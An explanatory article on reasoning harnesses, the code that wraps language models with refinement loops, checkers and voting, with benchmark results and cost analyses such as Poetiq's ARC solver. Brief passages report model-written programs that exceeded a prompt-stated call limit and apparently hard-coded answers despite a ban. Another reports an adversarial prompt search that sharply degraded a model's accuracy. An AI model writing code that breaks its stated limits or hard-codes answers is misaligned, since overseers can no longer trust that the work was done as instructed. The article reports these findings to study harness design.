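# Reasoning harnesses: code that wraps a language model to make it reason better

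## What a reasoning harness is

A reasoning harness is a computer program that calls a large language model, usually many times, to get better answers to hard problems than the model gives when asked directly. The model does not change. The code around it builds each input, checks or combines the outputs, and ends the run. Some harnesses are simple. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) describes early systems that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a loop that keeps a set of candidate solutions, expands them, and occasionally discards those that fail a check.

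A language model takes in text and produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The input text is the prompt, and running the model on a prompt to get an output is a call. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in a single call, counting both prompt and output. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine which tokens it produces. Training sets the weights, and using the model doesn't change them.

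A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that a model "answers one prompt and stops." Even an ordinary chatbot depends on a program that sends the earlier conversation back with every new message. For a second call to take account of the first answer, or of an error message, some code has to put that text into the second prompt. That code is the harness, and the model inside it is the base model.

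Some definitions of a harness are broader than others. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness as a "stateful program" around a language model that chooses what goes into the prompt at every step. "Stateful" means that the program stores information between calls. Gai and colleagues count any algorithm that can call the model, so their definition includes a script that asks the same question twenty times and returns the most common answer.

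### The simplest useful harness

Most of the idea fits in nine lines of pseudocode:

```
solve(task, max_tries):
    prompt = task
    repeat max_tries times:
        answer = call_model(prompt)
        errors = check(answer)
        if errors is empty:
            return answer
        prompt = task + answer + errors + "Fix these errors."
    return "no answer found"
```

The function `check` can be a set of software tests, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, or another call to a model prompted to look for mistakes. Anything used as `check` is called a checker, and the cycle of proposing, checking and revising is called a refinement loop.

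Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the checker runs two tests: the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5. On the first call, the model writes a function that sorts the list and returns the middle element. It passes the first test but fails the second, because it picks the third element of the sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4 and returns 3. The harness then builds a new prompt from the original task, the faulty function and one line of feedback: "For 4, 1, 3, 2 the function returned 3, expected 2.5." On the second call, the model adds a case for lists of even length that averages the two middle elements. Both tests pass, and the harness returns the function.

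The model only wrote two functions. Ordinary code ran the tests, kept the failed attempt, assembled the new prompt, and ended the loop. The harness also catches only the errors its tests cover. Neither test tries an empty list, so the harness can return a function that crashes on one.

### Scaffolds, programs and harnesses

De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word "harness" from the Old French *harneis*, meaning war gear, to the straps that join a draught horse to a cart, and then to software. A test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine learning researchers borrowed the term for the evaluation harness, which gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades it. The newest sense is the agent harness, the software that lets a model act. The last two are often confused because both appear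 in the same experiment, where the evaluation harness assigns the tasks and grades the results, while the agent harness does the tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the two and adds that testing "an agent" always means testing the model and its harness together.

Early reasoning harnesses went by other names. In *Large Language Model Programs*, Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2023) proposed that a conventional program should hold the state of a task and show the model only the information needed for the current step. Their example program answered yes-or-no questions using a large collection of paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. Asking the model directly whether a paragraph was relevant worked barely better than chance, at 53% to 56%. So their code measured the probability the model assigned to the question when it followed each paragraph, and ranked the paragraphs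 by that probability. The right paragraph ranked first out of 100 in 79% of cases. A second stage searched over chains of reasoning steps built on the selected paragraphs. The system outperformed chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to write out intermediate steps in one answer) by 6.4%, with no further training.

"Scaffold" later became the common word, and Gai and colleagues still use it interchangeably with "harness". In its glossary, Hugging Face tries to distinguish the two, using "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output formats that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and decides when to stop. But it also acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model, and that the terms have no universally accepted definitions.

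The term "reasoning harness" is newer still. It came into wider use with Y Combinator's *The Fastest Path To Super Intelligence* (2026), a podcast interview with Ian Fischer, co-founder of the startup Poetiq, published on February 27, 2026. Poetiq's harness had scored 54% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. In the recording, from the show Light Cone (2026), the host says "reasoning harnesses". Fischer says more casually that "people are calling these things harnesses now", and describes them as code, prompts and data built on top of one or more language models.

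A reasoning harness differs from an agent harness mostly in purpose. An agent harness such as Claude Code or Codex gives a model tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and permissions that limit their use. De Macedo sets four conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface through which the model can observe and change an outside environment; active management of what enters the context window; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The median program above doesn't meet the tool condition, because only the surrounding code runs anything. The script that asks twenty times and takes a vote meets neither the tool condition nor the loop condition. Both are still reasoning harnesses, because their purpose is to get better answers out of a fixed model.

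The two kinds overlap a lot in practice. A coding agent that runs a test suite, reads the failures and edits its code follows the same refinement loop, except that the model chooses when to run the tests. So a lot of the evidence on reasoning harnesses comes from coding agents.

### Four ways to get a better answer

The easiest thing a developer can do about a median function that fails too often is to reword the prompt, perhaps by adding a reminder about lists of even length or a worked example. This is prompt tuning, whether a person does it by hand or a program searches over wordings, and it still leaves a single model call with no check on the output.

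Changing the harness means changing the procedure, for example by adding the loop above, collecting five answers and voting, or splitting the job into parts. Such a procedure, written as code, is called a reasoning strategy. Fischer says these strategies raised performance on one very hard task from 5% to 95%.

Changing the weights means further training, usually fine-tuning on examples of the task. On Light Cone, Fischer argued that this is a trap for small companies. They pay to collect data and train, and then a new general model beats their tuned one, whereas a harness can call the new model instead. Fischer, who sells harnesses, has a commercial interest in this argument. It seems right that the code will usually still run with a new model, but the gain may not carry over, so it needs measuring each time.

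Finally, the developer can let the model think longer. Reasoning models are language models given extra training to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Their providers usually offer an effort setting from low to high. Raising it lets the model generate more tokens in a single call, without any change to the surrounding code.

These categories overlap. The newsletter writer loafengr, in *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, grants that a prompt is technically a very restricted scaffold. Techniques also move from one category to another. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, cites chain of thought, which outside researchers first wrapped around GPT-3 and OpenAI eventually built into its reasoning model o1.

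Gai and colleagues tested whether training can replace a harness altogether. They put Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in a harness that arranges calls as a tree. The calls at the tips propose solutions independently, and the calls further in combine them into new ones. With 85 calls per problem, the model got 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right in this harness. They then fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of those runs to carry out the whole process in one pass. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Switching to a model with 4 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) closed the gap.

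In a separate experiment on modular arithmetic, a model trained to write a longer chain of thought caught up with, and then passed, a shorter-chain model with a search harness. So a bigger model or longer thinking can provide some of the same benefit as a harness. These experiments used small models on narrow tasks, though, and the tradeoff could be quite different for the largest commercial models.

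### The recurring benchmarks

Work on reasoning harnesses often uses the same few tests. ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the format but requires more steps, so a typical task takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score on ARC-AGI-2 of 91.25% in this year's competition, up from 24.03% the year before.

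ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. Its score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, which compares the number of actions the AI system takes on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, roughly the median among people who finished that level:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

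If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25% for the level; if it needs 100, it gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline. Later levels count more toward the score, so in a game of five levels a system that completes only the first three can get at most 40%. According to the foundation's report, only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a harness can use reasoning steps and tool calls to plan at length between moves without losing points.

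Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from experts in many fields, and is hard even for people with doctorates in those fields. It tests specialised knowledge as much as reasoning. LiveCodeBench Pro tests whether a model can write code that solves problems from programming competitions such as Codeforces and the International Olympiad in Informatics. It keeps adding recent problems because they are less likely to be in a model's training data. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a complete technical job. Anthropic's examples include building the Linux kernel from source and training a machine learning model. A model needs tools to attempt these jobs, so every Terminal-Bench score measures the model and its harness together.

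Test sets differ in who has seen the questions, which matters as much as the questions themselves. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Anyone can download the public set, so a developer can adjust a harness to it, knowingly or not. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Only a very small number of trusted parties have the private set, which ARC Prize uses to score its competition. The semi-private set is less exposed than the public set but more exposed than the private one. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send tasks to outside servers, and it acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible even though providers agree to retain no data.

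A large gap between public and semi-private scores can be a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system has adapted to particular questions rather than to the skill they test. Before accepting an outside submission, ARC Prize requires the two scores to agree within 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 and within 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The direction of the gap is also hard to interpret on ARC-AGI-3, because the public games are described as easier than the private ones in the April 2026 report, but as harder than the semi-private set in the current policy.

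### What "outperforms its base prompt" compares

Developers often say that a harness outperforms its base prompt, meaning that the same model solves more of the same tasks inside the harness than with direct prompting. In direct prompting, the model gets the task in one prompt and its reply counts as the answer. The comparison is valid only if the rest of the set-up is the same.

Readers first need to know the model version, since "GPT" or "Claude" covers many models of very different strength. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the sort of detail they need by specifying GPT-5.4 at the "xhigh" effort setting, inside version 0.114.0 of the Codex command-line tool.

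Thinking effort can change a model's score enough to hide the effect of the harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one model in one minimal harness scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum (and, oddly, 35.2% with the effort set to "none"). Comparing a new harness at maximum effort with a baseline at low effort could therefore show a gain of 45 points even if the new harness had no effect. Comparing harnesses at the same effort avoids this problem. With effort held at "high", changing only the harness raised the same model's score from 54.8% to 99.9%.

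The harness and the baseline also need to have the same tools. If only the harness can run code, the difference between their results includes the benefit of running code. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it run programs it wrote, and warned that the results describe the model and its tools combined.

Some of a harness's advantage may come from repetition alone, since a harness that makes 85 calls has 85 chances to find the right answer. A stricter baseline gives the plain model the same budget, for instance by sampling 85 answers and taking a vote. A better harness does not always cost more. In the GPT-6 Astra comparison at high effort, the better harness cost $18,817 and the worse one $40,705.

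The results of even a well-matched comparison apply only to the tasks tested. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol on long-context problems, first directly and then inside several existing harnesses. The model averaged 60% with direct prompting, 68% with mini-swe-agent, and 40.5% with OpenCode. On problems that involved finding pairs of equivalent programs, it scored 44% with direct prompting and zero with OpenCode.

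## What code adds that a better prompt does not

Fischer's claim of a rise from 5% to 95% implies a very large difference between a prompt and a program. Fischer said on Light Cone that the model was Gemini 1.5 Flash and that the work came from Fischer's last paper at Google DeepMind. The 5% was the score after the team had "manually optimized the prompts really hard", and the team also built the reasoning strategies by hand.

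Fischer did not name the paper or the task, but *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical figures for the same model on the TravelPlanner benchmark, so this is almost certainly the experiment. Each TravelPlanner problem lists transport, accommodation, restaurants and attractions, along with a traveller's budget and preferences. The model has to write a plan that satisfies all the constraints. The paper's harness, Mind Evolution, keeps a population of plans. An ordinary program scores each plan and lists its faults, and the model then revises and combines the better ones.

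| Method (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 180 problems) | Solved | Average calls | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 5.6% | 1 | $0.001 |
| Independent attempts until one passes, up to 800 | 55.6% | 472 | $0.47 |
| Ten separate threads of repeated revision | 82.8% | 280 | $2.75 |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 174 | $0.29 |

The number is correct, but it is the difference between a single call and about 174 calls plus a grading program. Repeated attempts with no further strategy can produce more than half of the gain, as long as a program can check whether a plan is good.

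The grading program also enforces rules that the problem leaves out. For example, it rejects plans that fail to return to the starting city or that visit the same restaurant twice. Lee, Fischer and colleagues suspect that independent attempts did poorly because the model was never given these rules. A prompt that included them might have scored well above 5%, in which case part of the gap comes from missing information and has little to do with code.

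Prompt wording also mattered inside the loop. A stripped-down version of Mind Evolution solved 46.1% of the problems. Having the model criticise a plan before rewriting it raised this to 71.1%, and adding task-specific instructions raised it to 76.1%. Both are largely changes to the prompt. Passing the grading program's written feedback back to the model then raised the score to 91.1%.

### How prompt tuning works

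Software can tune a prompt if it has a set of training tasks, a way to score the answers, and a source of new prompts to try.

*DSPy* (2023) introduced a programming framework that improved prompts mostly by finding good worked examples. The software ran a program on training questions and kept the runs that passed the scoring test, including their intermediate reasoning, as possible examples for the prompt. It then tried random selections of those examples and kept the selection that scored best on a second set of questions.

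The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, help correct Fischer's story. With GPT-3.5, a bare prompt got 24% of the development questions right. Two rounds of tuning raised that to 64.7% without changing the procedure. An untuned program that sampled five chains of reasoning and then had the model compare them scored 65%.

Tuning raised that five-chain program's score to 83%, but a tuned chain-of-thought prompt scored 80.3%. The extra calls added 15 points before tuning and fewer than 3 afterwards. So at least on easy maths, a good prompt can bring the same improvement as a more elaborate program.

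Newer methods rewrite the instructions themselves. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a system of model calls as

Φ = (*M*, *C*, *X*, *Y*)

where *M* is the set of model calls, *C* is the control flow (the code that decides which call runs when), and *X* and *Y* are the input and output formats. Each call has a prompt, π, and weights, θ. This gives a neat definition of the different kinds of change. Prompt tuning changes π, further training changes θ, and a new reasoning strategy changes *C*. GEPA leaves θ and *C* alone and searches for the prompts with the highest average score, within a fixed budget of runs. It works like this:

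1. Pick a prompt from a pool that at first contains only the original.
2. Run the system on a few training tasks. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, and any text the grader produces, such as compiler errors.
3. Show a model the prompt, the records and the scores, and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the same few tasks with the new prompt, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
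5. Otherwise, score the new prompt on a larger validation set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

If step 1 always picks the current best prompt, the search tends to get stuck on small variations of one idea. GEPA instead keeps prompts that are the best on at least one validation problem, drops those that another prompt matches or beats on every problem, and picks among the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on more problems. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this gained 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always picking the best.

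Across six benchmarks, prompts tuned by GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 65.2% and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, raised Qwen3 8B's average to only 48.9% despite using about six times as many runs, though it did better than GEPA on competition maths. The prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B also improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points without further tuning.

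The tuned prompts mostly contain advice about the task. One of the six benchmarks has questions that require two rounds of searching. The starting prompt for the second search was one line naming the inputs and the output. The tuned version contains an explanation that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and advice to search next for whatever is missing. For instance, if the question is about a whole region and the first search found the population of a small parish, the next query should name the region.

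In one experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the prompt limited performance even though a harness was already in place. GPT-4o wrote low-level programs for an AMD chip in a harness that allowed up to ten attempts and returned compiler errors and performance measurements after each. Its programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. A single tuned prompt in the same harness raised this to 26.85%. This result reverses Fischer's order of importance, probably because GPT-4o knew little about the new chip and more attempts would not have supplied that knowledge.

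### What a program can guarantee

A model may not follow even a good prompt. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running their search in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse. The search settled on a prompt containing trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a US high-school maths competition, from 76% to 10%. Most of the replies ended with the placeholder for the final answer, copied word for word, instead of an actual answer. One line of code could have detected those replies and queried the model again.

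Code can enforce the order of the steps. A program can call a critic after every draft, including drafts that look finished. If the instruction "now criticise your answer" is only in the prompt, the model can skip it or follow it in half a sentence.

Code can also run a program and get its actual output. A model without an interpreter can only predict what the program will print, and the prediction may be wrong. The model can also make mistakes in arithmetic and bookkeeping. A variable set to 16 still holds 16 after fifty model calls, whereas a model has to copy the number correctly each time it uses it.

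Code can get independent attempts from a model by calling it several times. If a single prompt asks for five different solutions, the model writes each one with any earlier ones in its context, so it can repeat an early mistake in all five. Separate calls avoid this, although they can still share mistakes that the model tends to make.

Finally, code can stop a run when it reaches a limit. *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (Biswas, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an accidental example of a limit that was stated only in the prompt. A large model wrote small programs that could call a smaller model. Its instructions set a limit of ten calls per program, but the software didn't enforce it. The median question took 6 calls, but one took 90, counting any retries. The instructions also banned writing answers directly into the code, but a scan found what looked like literal answers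 in 43 of 3,569 programs.

These guarantees cover only the procedure. A program will carry out a bad rule as reliably as a good one. In the same experiment, the function that read the smaller model's answers took the first standalone capital letter as the answer, so it would count a reply beginning "A desert is dry" as a vote for option A.

### One trip planned both ways

A trip-planning problem printed by Lee, Fischer and colleagues illustrates the difference. A traveller wants to visit five European cities in 16 days: Madrid for 5 days, Santorini for 6, and Zurich, Frankfurt and Riga for 3 each. There is a show in Madrid from day 3 to day 7 and a wedding in Santorini between day 7 and day 12. A day of travel counts towards both cities. The traveller also takes only direct flights, but this example uses only the dates.

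A developer can state the rules clearly in the prompt and add a reminder such as "make sure the days add up to 16". Gemini 1.5 Flash, answering in one call, put the traveller in Madrid from day 1 to day 7 and ended the trip in Riga on day 19. The reminder might have helped, but the model would have checked the total the same way it planned the trip, by writing more text, and could have made the same mistake again.

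With code, the check is a few lines long:

```
for city, first, last in plan:
    days = last - first + 1
    if days != required[city]:
        report(city, days, required[city])
if last != 16:
    report("trip length", last, 16)
```

The code that checks plans finds three errors in the plan above: 7 days in Madrid instead of 5, 4 days in Riga instead of 3, and a trip of 19 days instead of 16. The harness includes these findings in the next prompt. Mind Evolution eventually found a plan that visits Frankfurt (days 1 to 3), Madrid (3 to 7), Santorini (7 to 12), Zurich (12 to 14) and Riga (14 to 16). On 320 validation problems of this type, a single model call per problem solved 20.6%, and Mind Evolution solved 96.2%.

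Code could also find the order of the cities. That order determines all the dates, and five cities have only 120 possible orders, so a program can try every one. Six orders fit the dates, and the program can use the list of flights to choose among them. The model would then only have to turn the traveller's paragraph into numbers. An earlier system, which Lee, Fischer and colleagues cite, took roughly this approach on TravelPlanner. It had GPT-4 translate each problem for a formal solver and solved 98.9% of the validation set. But someone has to work out a reliable translation for each new kind of problem, which can take a lot of expertise.

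### Experiments that compare prompts with code

The ideal experiment would put the same reasoning procedure in a prompt and then in code, and keep everything else the same. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) comes fairly close.

"Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools" gives models four tools, which analyse the question, recall similar solved problems, examine the current answer, and backtrack from a mistake. Each tool is another call to the same model with its own prompt. When the model calls a tool, the harness pauses the model's reply, runs the separate call on only the inputs that tool needs, and inserts the result. The model chooses which tools to use and when. The paper compares this with an existing prompt that has the model follow eight steps, from restating the problem to verifying the solution,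 in a single reply.

| Accuracy on 50 maths problems | Question only | Eight-step prompt | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

Separate calls scored 6 to 14 points higher than the structured prompt for all four models. Ebouky and colleagues attribute the gain to isolation, because each call includes only the context it needs and so has less to distract the model. That's plausible, but the gain may have other causes, since the eight steps in the prompt differ from the four tools and the models with tools could also write code.

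Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.9% and 79.5% with each of the four tools alone, nearly as high as with all four together. If the choice of tool hardly matters, much of the gain may come from what the conditions share, such as the instructions to reason before answering or the ability to write code.

In a separate test, the tools raised GPT-4.1's score on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, from 26.7% to 43.3%. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 44.6% without them, so training a model to reason had already produced about the same improvement.

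*Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tested code and prompting separately and together. Its method, CodeAdapt, lets a model alternate between writing text and Python. The harness runs the Python, keeps its variables between turns and returns the output.

CodeAdapt also adds to the prompt two worked examples that the model produces itself. The model attempts five practice problems six times each. The harness takes the three best attempts at each problem and tests whether showing each one to the model helps it solve the other four. The two most helpful attempts become the examples. This takes 90 runs per task, and preparing a model for all eight tasks cost less than $25. The tasks ranged from fixing typos to logic puzzles and competition maths.

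| Average score over eight tasks | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 44.7 | 47.6 |
| With worked examples | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| With code | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| With both | 70.1 | 68.0 |

(The "with code" row averages the published scores for the individual tasks.)

Code and examples each added between 3 and 6 points on their own, but more than 20 together. In the game Countdown, for example, the player has to combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Computers are good at this sort of search, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 36.8% with a plain prompt and only 27.4% when it could also run code. With examples showing how to use the code, it scored 98.9%. Being able to run code is of little use if the model doesn't write the right program, and a better prompt can fix that.

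Across the four models in the study, CodeAdapt averaged 66.5, against 61.9 for related reasoning models. The reasoning models were still far ahead on competition maths, with 71.8 against 48.8. The reasoning models had no worked examples, so the comparison somewhat favours CodeAdapt.

The largest gains, and the hardest to interpret, come from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. For each multiple-choice question, a large model wrote a Python program that broke the question into parts, sent the parts to a small model and picked an answer from the replies. Across six small models and nine sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 38.1% to 66.2%, excluding cases where a small model got nothing right on its own.

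Some of the improvement comes from fixing broken formatting. Llama 3.2 11B went from 1.2% to 84.6% on medical exam questions, but 1.2% is far worse than guessing, so the model was probably failing to format its answers as expected. Where the small model already got more than 30% right, the average gain was still large, at 14.1 points. Some individual gains are also convincing. For example, Gemma 4 E2B rose from 52.9% to 91.6% on the same medical questions.

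Still, the small models used about seven times as many tokens inside the programs, and nobody tested them with that many tokens and no program. More importantly, the large model had read each question before writing the program for it. For a question about where fog is likely, its program defined fog and compared how moist each place was, so the small model received a good deal of the large model's knowledge along with the procedure. The large model was right 81.6% of the time when it answered the questions itself, so asking it directly would work better than having it write a program for every question.

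The programs also lowered some scores. In the main comparison, this happened only on Time-MQA, a set of questions about data that changes over time, and only for the three models that started with the highest scores on it. Gemma 4 E2B, for example, dropped from 61.7% to 56.2%. Biswas and colleagues suggest that splitting a question into parts can distract a model that could already answer it whole, though they haven't tested this.

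### Harnesses written in plain language

If a fixed procedure can get in a capable model's way, maybe the procedure should be advice. Pan and colleagues tried this by rewriting existing code harnesses as ordinary documents. Such a document sets out the stages of a job, what to save, when to retry, what evidence to collect and when to stop. They then compared three versions of each harness: the original code, the document given to the coding agent Codex as a plain prompt, and the document run by an "interpreter", which is itself a model that reads the document and hands out the work to other agents. The revised version of the paper reports these success rates for GPT-5.4 mini:

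| Benchmark | Original code | Plain prompt | Interpreted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 36.0% | 57.3% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 47.1% | 47.9% | 46.3% |

The plain prompt came first on all three. The documents were also much shorter than the code, with one harness taking 2,900 tokens instead of 60,100.

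This is the best evidence against the idea that reasoning strategies belong in code, but it has limits. The "plain prompt" went to Codex, which already supplies a loop, a command line and file storage, so the experiment removed one layer of code but left another beneath it. Pan and colleagues also kept tests, parsers and security restrictions in code, because those have to behave identically every time. The Terminal-Bench harness was also an imperfect comparison, because an automatic search had developed it using Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 76.4% with that model but evidently suited GPT-5.4 mini much less well, while written instructions left the new model free to work in its own way.

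On SWE-bench Verified, the written versions used about 2.2 million input tokens per task, nearly eight times as many as the code. On Terminal-Bench, they used less than half as many as the code.

Writing the harness as text also made it easy to add one instruction at a time. Telling the agents to keep their working state in files raised the OSWorld score from 44.4% to 58.3%. Telling them to develop several candidate solutions lowered the SWE-bench score from 73.0% to 71.4% and raised the average number of agent calls from 1.1 to 5.7. The instruction that helped got the model to use files, which code provides and which keep their contents exactly.

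In cases like these, it's hard to say where the prompt ends and the code begins. One practical way to tell is to ask whether a step still happens if the model ignores the instruction. In DSPy, replacing the `Predict` module with `ChainOfThought` only adds a reasoning field and the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, so it counts as prompting, although the programmer makes the change in the program. An instruction to run the tests before finishing is also prompting, even though the tests themselves are code, while a loop that doesn't end until the tests pass is code.

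Models that write their own programs fall in between. In CodeAdapt, the model decides when to use Python. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about 80% of its reasoning in code on logic puzzles, about 10% on a word-association task, and almost none on a reading comprehension test. Pan and colleagues imagine going further, with a model that directs other models without an outside harness. In CodeAdapt, the model picks the procedure, but a surrounding program still runs the code and cuts the model off after ten turns, 16,000 output tokens or four minutes of computing, with one last chance to answer.

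## Proposing, checking and revising answers

CodeAdapt lets the model decide when its program is good enough. In Poetiq's solver for ARC puzzles, that decision depends instead on ordinary code, which tests each program on the puzzle's own examples. Poetiq released the solver's code in November 2025, so anyone can see how this refinement loop works and make a decent guess at how the money is spent.

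### How Poetiq's solver works

An ARC puzzle usually comes with about three example pairs. The solver uses them twice, first to show the model the rule and then as tests. In the repository, Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025), a single run goes like this:

1. The harness shuffles the examples, puts them in a prompt and asks for a Python program that turns an input grid into the right output grid.
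2. It runs the program on each example input and compares the result with the known output.
3. If every example matches, the run stops. The program's output on the test input is the run's answer.
4. If not, the harness stores the program, its errors and a partial score for near misses. It then asks for a better program, showing the model up to five earlier attempts in order of improvement.
5. After ten tries, the run gives up and returns its best program so far.

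The configuration file from Poetiq (2025) has three presets for Gemini 3 Pro, a, b and c, which start one, two and eight of these runs in parallel. The harness can therefore make up to 10, 20 or 80 calls on one puzzle, plus retries when a call fails. It waits up to an hour for each reply. The runs differ because each gets its examples in a different order and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, is set to 1.0.

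The harness then has to choose among the runs. ARC allows two attempts at each test input, and only one needs to be right. The voting code, which Hale (2025) added to the repository, groups runs that produced identical test outputs. Groups with at least one run that passed all the examples go first, with the largest at the front. Runs that failed an example still count as votes if their test output matches that of a passing run.

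Suppose six of eight runs pass the examples. Three of them produce grid A, two produce grid B and one produces grid C. The other two runs each fail an example, but both also produce grid C. Their votes bring C to three, level with A, so the harness submits A and C and drops B. If no run passes the examples, the harness submits the most common grids from the failed runs, since this benchmark doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

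Writing and repairing Python programs for ARC was not a new idea. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, traces it back to Ryan Greenblatt's work in 2024. An observer also objected that Poetiq's ARC solver might not transfer to real applications. According to The Decoder, Poetiq agreed that the solver was specialised but said that the broader system behind it, which designs harnesses automatically, was meant for general use.

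### The score and what it cost

ARC Prize (2025) announced in December that it had verified the result. On ARC-AGI-2, the solver raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and increased the cost per puzzle roughly 38-fold, from $0.81 to about $31. Over the 120 semi-private puzzles, that means about 28 more solved, at a total cost of around $3,700 instead of $100.

Poetiq's headline was that it had beaten the record "at Half the Cost", a comparison with Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for much longer reasoning. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Deep Think had held the record with 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, while Poetiq's solver cost $30.57. The claim is true and even slightly understates the saving, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as a comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, the model inside the harness. Neither comparison shows how well Gemini 3 Pro would have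 done without the harness, given $31 worth of independent attempts per puzzle, filtered by the same examples.

Poetiq also reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. ARC Prize had measured that model without the harness at 37.6%, at $2.20 per puzzle.

TechTalks also writes that the system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. That is hard to reconcile with the system's cost, because two requests at the base model's price would cost about $1.60. In the code, every run calls the model at least once, so presets b and c can't average fewer than two calls per puzzle. Only preset a can, and each call would then have to cost more than $15, about 19 times the base model's cost for a whole puzzle.

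The most likely explanation is that Poetiq counted requests for each run separately. Eight runs with just under two requests each would make about 15 requests in total, at around $2 per request.

That is still over twice the base model's cost for a whole puzzle, but writing and debugging a program may take far more reasoning than filling in a grid. The number of requests is a poor guide to cost, because the amount of reasoning in a single reply varies enormously. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

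Later systems have beaten these scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a March survey, listed 72.9% at $38.90 per puzzle for a system by Land that combined GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5. In February, Imbue (2026) reached 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though only on the public puzzles. This year's competition winner scored 91.25%, so ARC-AGI-2 scores now leave little room to distinguish a good harness from a mediocre one.

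### What a checker can and can't fix

How far a loop like this can go depends on how good its checker is, and some simple probability shows why. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right. Let *t* be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A right answer gets through with probability *pt* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, so

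P(right, given accepted) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer (*t* = 1) and one in ten wrong answers (*f* = 0.1). If the model is right 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 300 right answers, which all pass, and 700 wrong ones, of which 70 pass, so 81% of accepted answers are right. On a harder task, where the model is right only 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones. With *t* and *f* unchanged, all 50 right answers and 95 of the wrong ones pass, so only 34% of accepted answers are right.

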